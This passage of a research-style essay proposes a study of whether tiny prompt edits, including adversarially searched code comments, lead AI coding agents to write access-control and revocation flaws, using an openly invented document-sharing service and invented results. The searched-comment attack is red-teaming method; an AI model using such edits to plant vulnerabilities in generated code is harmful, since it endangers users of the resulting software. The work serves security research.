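False alarms become the bigger problem when the flaw is rare. Suppose one application in 1,000 lacks a login, and a judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the others. Among 100,000 applications, it would raise 90 correct alarms and almost 5,000 false ones. Someone has to check each alarm by running an exploit test or reading the code.

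### Many edits and few tasks

Fisher's exact test works well for a single edit with few runs. It holds the total numbers of secure and vulnerable programs fixed and calculates how often a random division between the two prompts would be at least as uneven. If the original prompt yields nine secure programs in ten runs and the edited prompt yields three in ten, the p-value is about 0.02.

That is decent evidence if the experimenter tested only this edit. If she tested 2,000 harmless edits, up to 100 could pass the 5% threshold by chance. Sternfeld and colleagues handled this with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With $m$ edits, the threshold for the p-value at rank $k$ is

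$$\frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The method finds the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold and accepts every edit up to that rank. With 2,000 edits, the threshold is 0.000025 at rank one and 0.000125 at rank five. A fall from nine secure programs in ten to none has a p-value of about 0.00012, so one such edit would not pass alone, but five would pass together. The correction limits the false discovery rate, so if 40 edits pass, no more than about two should be false positives.

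All these comparisons share the same original prompt, so if its ten runs happen to be unusually secure, every edit will look harmful. Running the original a few hundred times makes this less likely and adds little computation, since there is only one original for thousands of edits.

Outputs from the same task also aren't independent evidence about tasks in general. Suppose an experimenter runs 30 tasks 100 times each and finds no structural flaw. If the task made no difference to the risk, she could treat the results as 3,000 independent outputs and put the upper limit on the risk at 0.1%. If each task either always or never produced a structural flaw, she would effectively have only 30 observations, and up to 9.5% of similar tasks could still produce one. Real tasks probably fall between these extremes, and adding tasks usually helps more than adding runs.

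Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 32 models by generating 100 programs per model for each of CWEval's 119 tasks. They analyzed the results with a statistical model that groups them by task, because treating each model's 11,900 programs as independent would have greatly overstated the evidence.

### Retesting the worst edit

The measured effect of the worst edit in a search is almost certainly larger than its true effect, as with the most extreme of CrowdStrike's phrases. Suppose an experimenter tries 2,000 edits with ten runs each on a model that writes vulnerable code 10% of the time, and none of the edits has any effect. There is still a 96% chance that at least one edit will yield five or more vulnerable programs in its ten runs. That edit would appear to have raised the rate from 10% to at least 50%.

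To rule out chance, she can run both prompts again after choosing the edit and count only the new results. If the rate really is 50%, about 25 new runs of each prompt will usually confirm it. If the first result was due to chance, the new rate will fall back to around 10%. If she retests only one edit, she doesn't need to correct for the other 1,999, but if she retests ten, she has to correct for ten.

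Greedy decoding complicates the retest, because another run on the same machine will usually produce the same program. The experimenter can vary the batch size and hardware to see whether the flip persists. She can also repeat the comparison at a higher temperature, as Sternfeld and colleagues did. A flip that appears only on the original machine is still a real observation, but a developer using the same model elsewhere may never see it.

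## A study that would settle the question

No experiment so far combines a very small edit, a task large enough for a structural flaw, and repeated runs of both prompts. A study that did could use tasks like the following constructed example, a service for sharing documents. The service, its flaws and all its results are invented, and nobody has run a model on it. The prompt gives these rules:

- Only a document's owner can change it, delete it or invite readers.
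- Invited readers can open the document.
- The owner can create a link that lets anyone open the document, and can revoke it later. A revoked link must stop working for the document's page, its download and its preview image.

### Choosing tasks

To show that a prompt edit introduces a vulnerability, the study needs tasks that the model usually completes securely with the unedited prompt. Many candidate tasks may not qualify. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 publicly deployed applications written almost entirely by AI agents and found 1,186 vulnerabilities, with broken access control among the most common types.

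Stating the permission rules in the prompt should help, and a test for logic flaws requires it anyway. Adding a general paragraph about security is riskier, because it can change what the agent builds. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, such a paragraph cut the scanners' findings by about a third. But agents given the paragraph also added login or session packages to 36 of 38 applications whose specifications had no users, compared with 17 of 38 without it.

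The experimenter runs each candidate prompt 20 times and keeps the task if at least 18 of the applications work and resist every attack. A task with a true success rate of only 80% would still pass about one time in five, so she discards these 20 runs and measures the baseline again later. She then freezes the prompts, tests, edits and analysis plan. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* froze its 100 specifications with a cryptographic fingerprint, which would reveal any later change.

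### Fixing the flaws in advance

Anna owns a document, Ben is an invited reader and Carla is a stranger with an account. The study looks for three flaws in the example:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Shortest repair found | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing owner condition | Carla can delete Anna's document | 7 tokens | Local |
| Reader can invite | Ben can invite Carla | 2 tokens | Logic |
| Revocation ignored | Carla can still use a revoked link for the page, download and preview | 114 tokens in five places | Structural |

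The owner condition needs the same repair as the earlier invoice query. To fix the invitation flaw, a programmer replaces `can_read` with `is_owner` in one permission check. Whether either behavior is a flaw depends on the service's rules. Most reviewers would guess that strangers shouldn't delete documents, but they couldn't guess whether readers may invite others, because some services allow it.

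The structural flaw comes from how the program makes links:

```python
# create a link: sign the document's number, store nothing
link = signer.dumps({"doc": doc_id})

# revoke it: report success, change nothing
return {"status": "revoked"}

# page, download and preview: accept any valid signature
doc_id = signer.loads(request.args["link"])["doc"]
```

A fairly short repair gives each document a version number for its links. The programmer adds a database column for the number (5 tokens), a function that reads it (32), the number in every new link (7), a command that raises it on revocation (22) and a check before every page (48). Shorter repairs would break something else, since changing the signing key would cancel every customer's links and renumbering the document would break its invitations.

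Revocation is both a feature and a protection, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand that a failed revocation counts as a security failure. If she counted it as a functional failure, every program with this flaw would be classed as broken and could never produce a flip.

The attack alone doesn't show how large a repair the program needs. Another program might store revocations properly but fail to check them on the download page, which is a local flaw. For each vulnerable program, reviewers who don't know which prompt produced it should look for the shortest repair that passes all the tests. The program counts as structurally flawed only if that repair exceeds 30 tokens and affects at least two components.

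Each task also needs one target flaw in each of four size ranges: up to 10 tokens, 11 to 30, 31 to 100, and over 100. Counting every flaw would give small flaws too much weight, because a service may have a dozen queries that could lack an owner condition but only one way of making links. The example would need two more flaws to fill the middle ranges.

### Edits and their controls

| Edit | Change | Control |
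|---|---|---|
| Typo | "revoke" becomes "revokr" | The same slip in "store" |
| Renamed identifier | `size` becomes `amount` in a function that formats file sizes | Another neutral name, `total` |
| Irrelevant phrase | The service is "for a beekeeping club" | "for an insurance broker" |
| Searched comment | Up to 20 tokens, found by a search | A random comment of the same length |

Every edit also has a control, a null edit of the same length. The typo leaves the revocation rule readable, and a separate description of the service's addresses repeats the rule. This description should use OpenAPI, a standard format for specifying web services, so that the tests can send their requests to the right addresses. In *BaxBench* (2025), three models wrote working programs 6 to 10 percentage points more often from OpenAPI descriptions than from plain text.

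Testing the renamed parameter and the comment requires a small file of existing code. The file must contain nothing related to security, because *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* found that agents imitate the code around them. On 20 pairs of C and C++ tasks, the share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower on average when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure.

The comment found by search needs the strictest limits. It may not give instructions or make claims about the program, since a comment such as "old links stay valid" would change the request. Reviewers should read every successful comment and reject any that breaks this rule. The search is limited to 500 applications per target flaw. During the search, the experimenter varies the wording of the request, as HackOde's search did.

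### Models and agents

This study needs only the finished code, unlike Sternfeld and colleagues' probes, so it can include closed models. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* shows that matched experiments on current agents are practical. It compared identical tasks in different surroundings using GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra for the C and C++ tasks.

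The study could reasonably test four systems: Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, GLM 5.3 in an open agent program, and GLM 5.3 writing the whole application in a single response. Comparing the two GLM systems would show whether an agent's later steps amplify or undo the effect of an edit.

Some models may refuse requests. *Discovery or Memorization?* lists all 20 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts to find vulnerabilities as blocked. Requests for ordinary applications should be refused less often, but the experimenter should still count refusals separately and run the attacks as scripts.

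Agent programs also change during a long study, which is another reason to run the edited and unedited prompts close together. Claude Code went through ten releases while *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* was generating its applications. That study ran the two versions of each prompt back to back, so both versions used the same release in 196 of the 200 pairs.

### Generating, scoring and confirming

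The study should count what *SPLASH* (2026) calls security hallucinations, which are programs that pass every functional test but fail at least one security test. It must also record which security test failed. The exploits in AutoBaxBench, a set of web application tasks, normally report only the first type of vulnerability they find, so *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* had to split the exploits. Without the split, an exploit that found a missing owner condition could fail to report a broken revocation scheme in the same application.

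To test revocation, Carla uses the link to open the page, the download and the preview. Anna then revokes the link, and all three must fail when Carla tries them again. Anna creates a new link, which must work. After the server restarts, the old link must still fail, which catches programs that keep revocations only in memory.

Before running any model, the experimenter checks the tests on a secure version of the service and on copies that each contain one of the flaws. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2025) automates this check by having a model add or remove a vulnerability and accepting an exploit only if it flags the vulnerable version and not the secure one.

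After the main runs, the researcher retests the edits that look most harmful by generating 100 new applications from each edited prompt, its control and the original prompt.

### Reading one set of results

Suppose she tests the document service more heavily than the other tasks, with 500 working applications per prompt from one system. The search for the comment is already over, so its row contains only fresh applications. These invented numbers are the applications with each flaw:

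| Prompt | Missing owner condition | Reader can invite | Revocation ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Typo in "revoke" | 30 | 17 | 6 |
| Control: typo in "store" | 28 | 14 | 5 |
| Renamed parameter | 11 | 15 | 4 |
| Control: another name | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| "for a beekeeping club" | 12 | 40 | 14 |
| Control: "for an insurance broker" | 11 | 16 | 6 |
| Searched comment | 14 | 18 | 60 |
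| Control: random comment | 13 | 16 | 6 |

Four edits and three flaws give 12 comparisons with the unedited prompt, so a cautious threshold for the p-value is 0.05/12, or about 0.004.

The typo triples the number of missing owner conditions (p ≈ 0.001), but the typo in "store" has almost the same effect. Misspelling a word seems to matter here, whether or not the word concerns security. Neither typo affects revocation. Renaming the parameter has no visible effect.

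The beekeeping phrase makes the logic flaw more common (p ≈ 0.0005), while the insurance phrase doesn't. Perhaps the model treats a hobby club as a place where members share freely. The beekeeping phrase may also affect revocation, but the rise from 5 to 14 (p ≈ 0.04) is weak evidence after 12 comparisons. If the true rates were 1% and 2.8%, about 900 fresh applications per prompt would usually be enough to confirm the difference.

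A shared cause would leave another trace in this row. If the logic flaw and the structural flaw were unrelated, we would expect about one application to have both:

$$500 \times \frac{40}{500} \times \frac{14}{500} \approx 1.1$$

If nine applications had both flaws, the phrase might be making the model careless about permissions in general, though perhaps only in some runs. The experimenter should make the same calculation for the unedited prompt, because the two flaws may tend to occur together even without the phrase.

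If the searched comment raised the rate of the structural flaw from 1% to 12% and hardly changed the other two rates, this would be strong evidence that a short comment can cause a structural flaw. It would also suggest that the comment affects the design of the links specifically, since a general shift towards insecure code should have raised the other two rates as well. An attacker would still fail in about seven out of eight applications.

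### The curve of flip rate against repair size

The main result combines all the tasks in one graph. The horizontal axis is repair size and the vertical axis is the flip rate, measured as the rate of the flaw after the edit minus its rate after a null edit. Each kind of edit needs its own curve, because a 20-token comment and a one-letter typo are not the same size. Here are three invented curves for typos, in percentage points:

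| Repair size | Flat | Steady decline | Sharp cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 tokens | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 60 tokens | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 150 tokens | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

A flat curve would mean that large flaws usually follow from a single decision, which the edit can change as easily as it can cause a small flaw. Shared causes would then be strong, and experiments on short functions would predict results for whole applications reasonably well.

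A steady decline in the flip rate would mean that larger flaws need additional decisions that are only partly linked. Suppose each step down the table requires one more omission. If the model made that omission independently 10% of the time, the flip rate would fall roughly tenfold at each step. If the rate only halved at each step, that would suggest that when the earlier protections are missing, the next one is missing too about half the time.

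A sharp cut-off has several possible explanations. Decisions may share a cause only when they are in the same component. An agent may notice and repair large flaws before it finishes. If GLM 5.3 shows the cut-off as an agent but not when it writes the application in a single response, the agent's later steps are probably responsible. Large flaws may also break the application badly enough that it fails the functional tests and is left out of the count, in which case the share of broken applications would rise after the edit.

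The curve can also fall because larger flaws are rarer to begin with. An edit that adds 1 to the log-odds raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 23%, but a flaw that starts at 0.1% rises to only 0.27%. The experimenter should plot the change in log-odds as well. If that curve is flat while the flip rate declines, the edit multiplies the odds of flaws of every size by the same factor.

Repair size is an imperfect proxy for the number of decisions. Among the tasks with the largest repairs, some targets should therefore have one obvious early cause, such as the unstored links, and others should consist of several separate omissions. If only the targets with an early cause flip, the number of decisions matters more than the amount of code.

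### Decision rules

One replicated pair of prompts that differ by a small edit is enough to show that the effect exists. The original prompt must reliably yield a secure application, and the edited one must yield working applications with a structural flaw significantly more often. Reviewers must agree that the edit didn't change the request. If none of 100 fresh applications from the original prompt has the flaw and nine of 100 from the edited prompt do, the p-value is about 0.003. That is still significant if the experimenter retests ten pairs, which lowers the threshold to 0.005. Another team should then get the same result on a different day. The same test applies to a logic flaw, except that the repair can be any size and the prompt must state the violated rule somewhere the edit doesn't touch.

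In the invented results, the comment found by search would meet this standard once replicated, but only for edits of up to 20 tokens. The results would not show whether a typo can have the same effect.

To test for control over which flaw appears, the experimenter should list the target flaws before the search. A target counts as hit if the winning comment raises the rate of that flaw by at least ten percentage points over a random comment, on applications and request wordings that the search never used. With 20 structural targets, six hits would give a success rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. No hits would still leave a true rate of up to 14% plausible. The experimenter should also run the same search for 20 local targets in the same tasks, because if it misses those too, its failure on structural targets is only weak evidence that large flaws are hard to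 trigger.

To measure how often small edits cause vulnerabilities, the study needs a representative sample of edits rather than the single typo in "revoke". Developers could agree to share their prompts exactly as typed, along with corrected copies. Each run would use a different real mistake, on tasks that resemble what those developers ask for. The result would be the difference in flaw rates between code generated from the typed prompts and code generated from the corrected ones, with a confidence interval that accounts for repeated runs of the same task.

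A negative result could only set an upper bound on the effect of small prompt edits. At most, it would justify a conclusion like "on 30 tasks and four systems, ordinary typos raised the rate of structural flaws by less than 0.5 percentage points, and searches of 500 applications hit none of 20 targets". Another model, a larger application or a longer search could still reveal a small edit that triggers such a vulnerability.

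### How many applications it would take

| Stage | Calculation | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 60 tasks × 4 systems × 20 runs | 4,800 |
| Typos, names and phrases | 30 tasks × 4 systems × 7 prompts × 100 runs | 84,000 |
| Searches | 20 tasks × 2 flaws × 2 systems × 500 runs | 40,000 |
| Confirming searched comments | 80 comments × 3 prompts × 100 runs | 24,000 |
| Confirming ordinary edits | 40 edits × 3 prompts × 100 runs | 12,000 |
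| Total | | 164,800 |

The seven prompts are the original, three edits and their three controls. In the typo runs, each application would use a different typo from the developers' sample. Each system would produce 3,000 applications per prompt type, enough to detect a rise from 1% to about 1.9% if the runs were fully independent. They aren't, so the real precision would be somewhat lower.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* used 27.8 hours of agent time for 400 applications, or about 250 seconds each. At that rate, the study proposed here would take about 11,000 hours of agent time, or under five days with 100 agents running at once. More complex applications would take longer, and the cost of using the models might limit the study more than time would.

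A much smaller pilot could test only whether any typo causes the flaw. The experimenter could try 500 different typos in the document service prompt, once each, then generate 100 new applications from each of the ten most suspicious prompts and from the original. This would take 1,600 applications and about 110 hours of agent time. The pilot could easily miss a harmful typo, since even one that caused the flaw half the time would have a 50% chance of looking harmless in its single run.

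### What existing benchmarks could supply

Existing work could supply many of the tasks and tests. Two BaxBench tasks come closest to the document service: SecretStorage, which stores users' secrets, and ImageTransfer, which lets users upload and share images. However, BaxBench's secure programs are only 5.9% longer on average than its vulnerable ones. A difference in length isn't the same as the size of a repair, but it suggests that most flaws in BaxBench's tasks are small.

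Von Arx and colleagues generate a new task in about two hours for less than $4, plus 15 minutes of human checking. At that rate, 60 candidates for this study would cost under $240 and take 15 hours to check. The team audited 71 of the exploits their method produced and found only one unsound. Their reviewers often disagreed about whether an exploit was thorough enough, so the tests for structural flaws would still need an expert. Their hardest tasks average five endpoints, which may be too few for some structural flaws.

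The experimenter could get realistic repair sizes from BAC-Bench, a collection in *ABSENTIA* (2026) that includes 30 published access-control vulnerabilities from 25 real web applications and the patched code. SecProbe, the repair benchmark by Luo and colleagues, would help in building targets of different sizes because users can set how many components a project has and how many routes lead to each vulnerability. The experimenter would still have to create the matched edits and the set of target flaws for each task, and measure the repair size of every vulnerable program.
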